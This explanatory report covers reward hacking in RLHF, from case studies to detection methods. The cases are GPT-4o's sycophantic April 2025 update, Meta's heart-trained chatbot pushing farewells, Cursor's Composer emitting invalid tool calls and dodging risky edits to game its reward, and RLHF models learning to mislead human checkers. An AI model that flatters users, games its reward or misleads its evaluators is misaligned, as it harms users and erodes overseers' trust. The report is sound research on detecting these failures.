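The final version's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when the judges were more independent. Meta's own reward models gave it a bigger lead than GPT-4 did, though it still won more than 60% of the comparisons GPT-4 judged. Human evaluators, working with a different set of prompts, preferred the largest model in 36% of cases, called 31.5% a tie, and preferred ChatGPT in the other 32.5%.

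### How Llama 2 forgot how to rhyme

The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta noticed this by reading outputs and did not publish a measurement.

The likely cause is how Meta trained the early versions. It used rejection sampling, fine-tuning each new version on best-of-N responses from the previous one. Meta apparently started again from the base model each time, so a new version could gain its predecessor's abilities only through the selected responses. The third version was fine-tuned only on responses from the second.

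An ability can fade under this procedure even if nobody dislikes it. Suppose half of the starting model's poems rhyme, and selecting poems with the reward model happens to halve the odds that a poem rhymes. Then 33% of the selected poems rhyme. If each version imitates its training data exactly, the figure falls to 20% in the second selection and 11% in the third. Training the third version on equal shares of all three sets would raise that last figure to about 21%.

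Meta responded similarly, adding the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data from then on. It reports, again without figures, that this brought considerable improvements and dealt with the problem.

Meta was already training the reward model on all its old comparisons, so keeping them would not have prevented the loss. It had, however, dropped the policy's old training examples. Nothing in Meta's account suggests that poems without rhymes scored higher, so this was forgetting and probably not reward hacking. A general collapse in variety also seems unlikely to explain the loss. When Meta sampled 25 responses to each of 20 prompts, it found that RLHF had removed most of the variety from factual answers, where it hardly matters, but had left much more in creative writing.

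Restarting the policy each round worked well in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, but their restarted policies learned directly from the new reward model rather than imitating selected outputs from an earlier policy.

### What Meta changed in Llama 3 and Llama 4

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds of post-training for its next generation of models. This time, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. Meta explains that recent comparisons better match the outputs of the policy that DPO is adjusting. It used the reward model more broadly, to choose the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt for fine-tuning. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and gave better results.

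Labellers could now edit the response they had chosen, which produced a ranking with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. This helps when both responses in a pair are poor, because editing can give the reward model a better example than any current policy would write.

Meta trained only on pairs in which labellers rated one response "better" or "significantly better". This is a sensible way to remove noise, but if near-ties become more common as a model improves, as they did with Llama 2, each round of labelling will yield fewer usable pairs.

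Some of Llama 3's formulaic habits had little to do with the timing of human feedback. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in its training data, much of which earlier models had written. It used simple rules to remove or alter these examples, and limited the share of examples containing phrases such as "I'm sorry".

Another fault came from DPO's loss. The preferred and rejected responses both end with the same special token, so the loss pushes that token's probability up in one and down in the other. Meta believes this conflict is why some models repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. It excluded formatting tokens, including this one, from the loss and added a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely. More comparisons would not have helped, because they would all have contained the same tokens.

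Meta also found that training its largest model on its own coding answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the model's code and used the errors and test results as feedback, which gave the model information it did not already have.

For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta changed the order of training again. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an unofficial compilation of what Meta has made public, lists light supervised fine-tuning, then online RL, then light DPO. Meta's reason was that too much fine-tuning and DPO can over-constrain a model before RL. "Online" RL doesn't necessarily mean that people judged the model's outputs during training.

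### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Besides paying labellers, companies with popular products can learn from their users' reactions, which cost almost nothing and arrive constantly. OpenAI added a training signal based on such reactions to an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

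OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

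Some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to a set of good results than to these vague concerns and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

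OpenAI knows what it changed, which tests it ran and what its testers told it, so there is little reason to doubt its account of them. The cause of the sycophancy is much less certain. OpenAI first wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had likely made the problem worse. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

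Changes that look harmless individually could add up. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of users' ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Adding the ratings at half weight makes the totals 1.1 and 1.0. The frank answer still scores higher, so a test of this change alone would look fine, but its lead has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. Any other change that favours the flattering answer by more than 0.1 would reverse the order.

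Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs signal, an experiment that would isolate the signal's effect. The rollback doesn't isolate it either, because it removed every change at once. It is also slightly unclear whether the signal was new, since the first account describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally shapes its models.

OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the extra flattery then looks like an improvement in the A/B test. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics are good, and will add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

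### Training on "Love" reactions

Meta has published a more controlled study of learning from users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose this "Love" reaction partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

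Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether a reply would get one. The replies all came from earlier models, so the data was collected offline. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

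| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The models became more cheerful and kept trying to end the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user kept typing gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye.

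People often give a heart as a friendly way to close a chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The farewell probably didn't earn the heart. More likely, a pleasant conversation led to both. The classifier could not tell the difference, and RL made farewells more common whether or not the conversation was over. (Han and colleagues had taken care that the classifier didn't favour long replies, and the length of replies hardly changed. Closing off one well-known exploit left others open.)

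These figures come from Meta, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The 9.7% increase is also less certain than it looks. At a rate of 0.1%, it amounts to about 97 extra hearts per million replies. The published significance test treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one user can give many hearts, so the real margin of error is wider. The wider margin matters less for the 28% increase because that increase is larger.

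Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive version, but percentages mean little for reward-model scores. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that labellers would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

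The classifier's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, about what the classifier predicted given the margins of error. Since training on the classifier did produce more hearts, this is not overoptimisation of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured. But hearts measure warmth, and Han and colleagues found the classifier poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalised proper refusals.

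Newer feedback might have helped with the farewells. If people rarely give hearts to a goodbye in the middle of a conversation, a classifier retrained on labels from the aggressive version's replies could have learned to score those farewells lower. Han and colleagues did not try this. Newer hearts would improve accuracy much less, because false and good answers get the same label when nobody reacts to them, and 99.9% of replies get no reaction.

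Their practical solution was to prefer the moderate weight. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of the people using it. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of automated tests, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is very fresh.

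Jackson and colleagues work at this speed so that the data come from the same version they are training, or very nearly, because they think older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error.

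Composer still learned to exploit its reward, in one case through tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose an attempt at a hard task earns +1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and fails 80% of the time. Its average reward is −0.6, so training makes such attempts less likely. An invalid call brings no penalty, so it becomes more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

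The other exploit was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer started asking questions instead of making risky edits that could be penalised. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Staff noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward function, though they don't describe the new formula.

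This second exploit also casts some doubt on the A/B results. If a model avoids risky edits, the proportion of its edits that users keep can rise even though it does less work. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many edits each version made in that test.

Cursor argues that live users make reward hacking harder to get away with, and that every exploit becomes a bug report. This is partly right, since a simulated benchmark has no users to complain. But in both of Cursor's examples, engineers corrected the problem by changing how behaviour was turned into reward. Another five-hour cycle with the old rules would have strengthened the exploit. Reward hacking also occurs outside live feedback. Cursor reports unexpected cases in Composer 2.5, which it trained on many artificial coding tasks, including some where automated tests supply the reward.

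### Plentiful feedback on the wrong thing

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor had far more feedback than any of the academic experiments, and Cursor's was only hours old, but in each case the feedback measured something narrower than quality. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, not whether it was good for them, and a heart records warmth. Cursor's rewards covered the edits that Composer made but missed the ones it avoided. Even if a reward model predicted any of these signals perfectly, training would still go wrong, so collecting the same signal more often or in greater quantity would not be enough.

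None of the three companies tested whether collecting feedback differently changed the outcome. OpenAI had no comparison that isolated the thumbs signal. Meta had a proper control group, but its versions differed in the weight of the reward and all relied on the same set of hearts. Cursor compared versions of Composer but did not compare a five-hour cycle with, for example, a weekly one. The cases are good evidence that reward hacking happens in products with abundant user feedback, but they don't show whether slower, older or scarcer feedback of the same kind would have reduced or worsened it.

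Cursor may run part of that experiment. Users now usually react to an edit within an hour of Composer suggesting it. Jackson and colleagues expect future versions to work alone for hours before the user looks at the result. Feedback would then be less frequent, but each reaction would be to a finished piece of work, which is closer to what users want from the model.

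## Methods for detecting reward hacking and degenerate outputs

Meta learned from reading Llama 2's poems that the model had stopped rhyming, and Cursor's staff noticed while monitoring Composer that it was asking too many questions. Developers can also look for such failures more systematically, using methods that need anything from a few seconds of computing to thousands of human judgements. The quicker methods mostly measure how much the outputs have changed, not whether they have got worse.

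### Human comparisons at successive checkpoints

The most direct test for overoptimisation is to plot both the reward model's score and people's preferences during training. The team saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and each one answers the same held-out prompts. Labellers compare each checkpoint's answers with those of a fixed baseline, such as the reference policy, without knowing which model wrote which. If later checkpoints score higher with the reward model but win fewer of these comparisons, the policy is overoptimised.

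This test needs a lot of labels. To detect a fall in win rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% level (two-sided), each checkpoint needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent comparisons. For a fall from 60% to 55%, that is

$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.2475)}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}530.$$

Detecting a fall to 50% takes about 385 comparisons per checkpoint, while detecting a fall to 58% takes about 9,500. Testing ten checkpoints with 1,530 comparisons each would take 15,300 comparisons, nearly a quarter of the number that Stiennon and colleagues collected for their final reward model.

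Even these figures are optimistic, because three labellers judging the same pair of answers do not provide three independent comparisons. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tightening the level to 0.5% for each test corrects for this, but raises the number of comparisons required from 1,530 to about 2,600.

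Testing two checkpoints directly against each other takes fewer comparisons than testing each against a baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one checkpoint beats the baseline 60% of the time and a later one beats it 55% of the time, the later one should beat the earlier one about 45% of the time. Distinguishing 45% from an even split takes about 750 comparisons in total, a quarter of the 3,060 needed to test both against the baseline. A team could therefore test each new checkpoint against its best one so far.

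Teams often use an AI judge instead of people, but a judge fitted to the same comparisons as the reward model can overlook some of the errors that the policy is exploiting. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained small Google language models and evaluated them with two automatic judges. One was a larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons as the reward models used in training. The other was PaLM 2-Large, a general model that followed written instructions and had not seen those comparisons. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking in the RL-trained policies.

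Checkpoint comparisons can also miss rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 turns into nonsense, the win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The comparisons can miss a loss of variety too, because each labeller sees only one pair of answers at a time.

### KL divergence

Monitoring KL divergence takes almost no extra computation, because RL training with a KL penalty already computes the log-ratios that are averaged to estimate it. When the divergence is high, the policy may be writing text unlike anything people have compared.

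This distance doesn't measure quality, though, and no single distance is safe for every project. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retraining the reward model made the same distance much less dangerous by the fourth round. A limit set for best-of-n sampling also doesn't transfer to RL, which moves the policy much further.

An obvious habit can also have little effect on the total. Suppose a policy used to begin 0.5% of its replies with "Okay" and now begins 60% of them that way. The contribution of this change alone is

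$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.005} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.995} \approx 2.5 \text{ nats}.$$

In a run that has moved 50 nats, nobody would notice it from the KL divergence, but counting opening words would reveal it immediately.

### Counting patterns in the text

Repetition is the easiest pattern to count. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and a simple repetition rate is the share of a text's n-grams that have already appeared in it:

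$$\text{repetition rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct n-grams}}{\text{total n-grams}}.$$

The sentence "the plan works well and the plan works well and everyone is happy" has 13 words and 11 three-word sequences. Three of these sequences ("the plan works", "plan works well" and "works well and") appear twice, which leaves 8 distinct ones and a repetition rate of 3/11, or 27%. If a policy writes a sentence of ten different words 20 times, the rate is 188/198, or 95%.

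Checking for a high repetition rate reliably catches looping text. The right threshold depends on the task, since songs, tables and code legitimately repeat. The rate also rises with length, so comparisons should use outputs of similar length.

This statistic measures repetition within each output, so it misses templates that recur across outputs, such as the "pls halp" summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' project. Such a pattern can be obvious across a set of summaries even if no single summary repeats itself much.

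Entropy can reveal this kind of sameness. Suppose 100 replies have 100 different openings before training, but afterward 60 begin with the same phrase and the other 40 still differ. The entropy of the openings, $-\sum p \log p$, falls from 4.6 nats to 2.1. Its exponential, the effective number of openings, falls from 100 to about 9. Researchers can also measure the entropy of the policy's choice of each next word. A low value means the policy has become nearly deterministic, though that may be appropriate for a question with one right answer.

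A program can also measure the similarity between samples by calculating the share of words or n-grams that each pair of outputs has in common. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would reveal a model that always tells the same joke, while comparing responses to different prompts would reveal a shared template. Word overlap misses a template that the policy paraphrases each time. Comparing numerical representations of meaning can catch some paraphrased templates, but it also rates two correct answers to the same factual question as similar.

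Researchers have measured copying by counting whole copied sentences and shared word pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues used the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both the source and the summary, with gaps allowed. Its length roughly doubled when they trained a summariser against an ensemble of reward models. But the summaries also doubled in length, and a longer summary usually shares a longer subsequence with its source. The share of each summary that was copied may have hardly changed, so dividing the copying measure by summary length is safer.

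Length also needs a baseline, which the comparisons used to train the reward model can provide. In the same study, people preferred slightly longer summaries, but the trained policy's summaries were far longer than those. The clearest case came from a helpful-assistant task, where about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the comparisons contained lists. After RL, the share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Labellers had shown no overall preference for lists, so the increase almost certainly came from the reward models.

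Another task rewarded summaries for being consistent with a news article. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. An alarm set only for excessive length would not have detected this, so alarms should cover both increases and decreases.

Eisenstein and colleagues chose these statistics after noticing the patterns by hand. Text statistics are easy to compute and repeatable, but their main weakness is that somebody has to think of the right thing to count. They also miss sycophancy and confident errors, which need not have any particular form.

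### Disagreement between reward models

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can warn of reward hacking without anyone specifying in advance what pattern to look for. If one model rates an output highly and the others don't, the high score may be an error.

The variance of raw scores can be a misleading measure of disagreement between reward models. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so two models' scores can be offset by a constant that varies from prompt to prompt. If one model scores two replies 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, both rank the replies in the same order and by the same margin, yet the variance of the scores for each reply is 25. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Comparing the models' rankings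 of several replies to the same prompt also avoids the problem.

They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, using a different random seed for each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they differed much more when choosing outputs. Given 16 candidates, two reward models with different pretraining chose different outputs as the best more than half the time, in both summarisation and helpfulness.

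The researchers also tracked this disagreement during RL. Every 2,000 steps, they had the policy generate five summaries of each post and measured how closely pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking. Agreement fell as training continued, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining. This drop could serve as a warning, and detecting it requires no new labels.

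The way a team builds the ensemble affects how much it will detect. Coste and colleagues varied only the random seed used in fine-tuning, which is cheap but leaves the models sharing everything that the base model learned in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models sharing their pretraining were too generous to one another's favourite outputs. (This also weakens Bai and colleagues' split-data test, because its two reward models shared their pretraining.)

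Reward models shared errors even when they were pretrained differently. All five members of the ensemble favoured longer summaries, and training against the ensemble amplified this preference. The comparisons contained no summaries nearly as long as those the policy later produced, so the models had no examples from which to learn when to stop rewarding length, or that would lead them to disagree about it.

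Ensembles of reward models detect errors that arise by chance when training one model. They are poor at detecting errors that the training data tend to produce in every model, and a larger dataset of the same kind wouldn't remove those errors. Maximum mean discrepancy can reveal some shared errors, but it needs scores from a gold model, which a team working with human labellers doesn't have.

### Outliers inside the reward model

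Another approach looks at how the reward model represents an output before scoring it. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model in two parts. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder turns this vector into a score. Training maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) - \gamma\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S \mid x_w)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(S \mid x_l)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

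where $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the preferred and rejected texts, $s_w$ and $s_l$ their latent vectors, $g$ the decoder, $N(0,I)$ a standard normal distribution and $\gamma$ the weight of the penalty.

The first term rewards correct predictions of people's choices. The second penalises the encoder for storing information about the text. This penalty is zero if the encoder stores nothing, because every text then has the same standard normal distribution. The objective therefore favours an encoder that keeps only features that help predict preferences, which is called an information bottleneck.

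Miao and colleagues found that outputs showing signs of reward hacking lay far from the original model's outputs in this space. Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures the gap. A clustering algorithm groups the policy's latent vectors, and the program finds the distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster $C_i$ to the nearest output of the original model. The index is

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i,$$

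where $|C_i|$ is the number of outputs in the cluster.

Suppose 100 outputs form one cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest original output. The index is 100 × 0.5 = 50. If 20 of those outputs move to a new cluster whose centre is 10 from the nearest original output, the index rises to 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 10 = 240. Every check must use the same number of outputs, because the index is a sum and grows with that number.

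In a 2024 experiment with a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of training against a standard reward model and then stayed high. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the latest change in the index is more than 10 times the average of all earlier changes. If earlier changes averaged 8, the jump of 190 in the example would be about 24 times the average and would stop the run. But if the index rises by the same amount at every check, the latest change always equals the average, so the rule never stops training, no matter how far the outputs drift. A fixed upper limit on the index would cover this case.

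Across 16 sets of prompts, the index jumped when outliers appeared. This is weak evidence that the index detects reward hacking, because the index itself measures outliers. GPT-4's separate labels are stronger evidence, since GPT-4 mostly found hacking among the outliers. But GPT-4's guidelines described overcautious, off-topic and repetitive replies, so the test provides little evidence that the index detects subtler failures such as flattery.

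Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with one that has a clearer statistical meaning. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a latent vector $s$ lies from the original outputs' mean $\mu$, relative to how much those outputs vary in each direction:

$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the space has two independent dimensions, and the original outputs have a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. An output 5 units from the mean in the first dimension has $D^2 = 25$, while one 5 units away in the second has $D^2 = 0.25$.

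If the original outputs are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and in two dimensions 1% of them will have a $D^2$ above 9.2. The first output is therefore an outlier and the second is ordinary. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's outputs beyond this 1% threshold, so a policy that has not changed should have a MOP of about 1%.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. During training against standard reward models, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They compared several distances on one model and dataset, and only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked outputs from normal ones. Before fitting the distribution, they discarded the original model's most unusual outputs so that the Gaussian assumption would hold better. This may cause false alarms, because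 some good outputs will then look more unusual than they are.

Both indices need an information-bottleneck reward model, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to hacked outputs. A team can still train a bottleneck model only for monitoring and optimise the policy against a different reward model.

The larger problem is that both indices measure distance from the original model's outputs, so they may flag a policy that learns to give better answers than the original model and will miss flattery that resembles the original model's. Miao and colleagues also add the distance to the training objective as a penalty, which improved results as judged by GPT-4. But once the policy has learned to keep the distance small, a low MOP is no longer independent evidence that it is behaving well.

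### Sudden transitions

A policy can change quickly, as the jump in the 2024 experiment shows. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents flawed rewards in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing model size or training length. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, once agents passed a certain level of capability, they switched to a different strategy and their true reward dropped sharply.

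Quality may decline too quickly to give warning. A good result may not hold at the next checkpoint or with a larger model. If a policy can learn an exploit within 100 steps, testing it every 1,000 steps could leave it training on that exploit for most of the time between tests.

Pan and colleagues suggested treating the detection of reward hacking as anomaly detection, where a detector is given a trusted policy and an unknown one and judges whether the unknown one is behaving badly. Their baseline detectors measured how differently the two policies chose actions, and which detector did best varied by task. Like InfoRM's indices, this approach can flag an agent that differs from the trusted policy because it is better.

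### A language model that reads the outputs

A language model can read thousands of outputs and describe patterns that researchers had not thought to measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) uses one during training in a method called Dynalize.

Every five training steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 responses from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives each response's reward-model score and whether that score is above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring responses, because training is about to make those responses more common, and describes any new fault it finds. The system accepts the description only if the fault appears in responses to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it.

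A smaller model then checks every training response against the list of faults. The policy's reward becomes

$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed faults in } y).$$

The system removes a penalty once no sampled response triggers it. People write none of the penalties and label none of the responses.

Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling and creative writing, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements, and the writing model on people's preferences between stories. They trained each policy for 200 steps of 512 responses, either with Dynalize or on the reward model alone. They estimated true quality with MindEval, which rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

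| | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. With Dynalize, the benchmark score also slipped a little from its peak, but it ended above the best checkpoint from ordinary training, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have matched it.

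The unpenalised policies also became repetitive. In counselling, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. The repetition spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the Reddit forum that the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

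GLM 5.2 was also the judge on both benchmarks, so it might have favoured a policy trained on its own advice. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling sessions. The advantage over steps 150 to 200 was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. The advantage therefore did not depend on having GLM 5.2 as the judge, but no people rated the results, and GLM 5.2 still played the patient in the sessions.

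About half of the counselling advantage comes from one criterion, which marks replies down for being repetitive or formulaic. The penalties target nearly the same thing. On the other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, the average gain was about 0.3 points. The improvement is broad, but it is largest on the criterion that depends most on a language model's opinion of style.

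The comparison also does not isolate how much of the benefit comes from reading outputs during training, because the instructions to GLM 5.2 already listed long answers, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical faults. A third run with a fixed list of penalties, written from those instructions before training, would show how much the continual reading adds.

Sampling limits what the method can find. If 10% of responses have a fault and it occurs independently across them, a sample of 32 will include it in responses to at least two prompts 84% of the time. If only 1% have it, this falls to 4%. The method can therefore catch faults that are becoming common, but it will usually miss rare, serious failures. It also detects a pattern only after the policy has begun to produce it.

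### Retraining the reward model on what was found

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether they could use the patterns they had found to fix the reward model. They paired high-scoring responses that had none of the listed faults with responses to the same prompts that had at least one, and labeled the faultless responses as preferred. This produced about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so.

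The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on held-out comparisons, and the old one was 78.5% accurate. When a new policy was trained on the new reward model without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Adding Dynalize to the new reward model gave better results than the reward model alone.

Most of the faults Dynalize found in this run were new. One new penalty was for replies so short they seemed dismissive, such as "Night." Many of the original penalties had been for padding, so the retrained reward model may have overcorrected. Asking several questions at once appeared under the same title on both the original and new lists, so retraining had apparently not fully removed that fault.

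This resembles the problem Gauthier and colleagues described, in which the policy has found another error by the time retraining corrects the last one. But this result does not show that fresh human feedback would fail in the same way. The new labels all came in one batch from a language model's list of faults, and the reward model stayed fixed after retraining. Human labellers judging the new policy's outputs might have objected to the curt replies as soon as they appeared.

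A similar failure occurred when the policy continued its own conversations with a simulated patient for up to four replies. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so in principle it could have penalised repetition, but the benchmark score still peaked and then declined.

### When human checkers approve wrong answers

Most of these detection methods are checked against human judgement, but RLHF can make that judgement less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about a long passage or solved programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, but they were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading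 questions and 18 on the programming problems.

A plot of human approval against reward would show an improvement even if the model had become only more convincing, not more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and people approve 80% of the correct ones, both before and after training. If approval of the wrong answers rises from 40% to 60%, overall approval rises from 60% to 70%.

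The team can expose the problem by separately measuring how often labellers accept the policy's wrong answers, which requires some questions with answers it can verify. Detecting a rise in this rate from 40% to 60% takes only about 95 wrong answers per checkpoint, compared with the 1,530 comparisons needed to detect a small change in win rate with the same power. This works only where someone can establish the right answer, and the policy may behave differently on questions that nobody can check. Giving labellers more time, or tools such as a program that runs the code, addresses the cause more directly.

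### From an alarm to the next batch of labels

An alarm from a cheap monitor is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a failure. Suppose hacking is present at 10% of checks, and the monitor raises an alarm at 80% of those checks and 10% of the others. Only 47% of alarms will then be genuine. A sensible approach is to run cheap monitors often and collect human comparisons only when one raises an alarm.

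The first batch after an alarm should pair flagged outputs with unflagged ones for the same prompts, and labellers shouldn't know which are which. Choosing pairs this way saves a lot of labelling. If 2% of outputs have a suspicious pattern, only about 39 of 1,000 random pairs will contain one output with the pattern and one without it. The batch should still include some random pairs, because the monitors will have missed some failures.

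The labellers' choices then determine what to do next:

- If they reject outputs that the reward model scores highly, the reward model is wrong and more comparisons of this kind should help. In simulation, adding the new comparisons to the old ones and restarting from the reference policy worked best.
- If they also prefer the flagged outputs, more labels from the same people will reinforce the pattern. The team should check a sample against verified answers or expert judgement. If the outputs turn out to be bad, it needs to change the instructions, the labellers or the time allowed.
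- If they see nothing wrong with any single output, the fault may lie in the whole set. One reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and no pairwise comparison will reveal that 60% of them do. Labellers need to see many outputs together, or the team can penalise the habit directly.

After retraining the reward model, the team should score the flagged outputs again. If their scores have not fallen relative to those of better answers, more RL will probably bring the pattern back. The team can also keep these outputs as a permanent test for old errors that return in later rounds, but the Dynalize results suggest that it will have to search again to find new ones.

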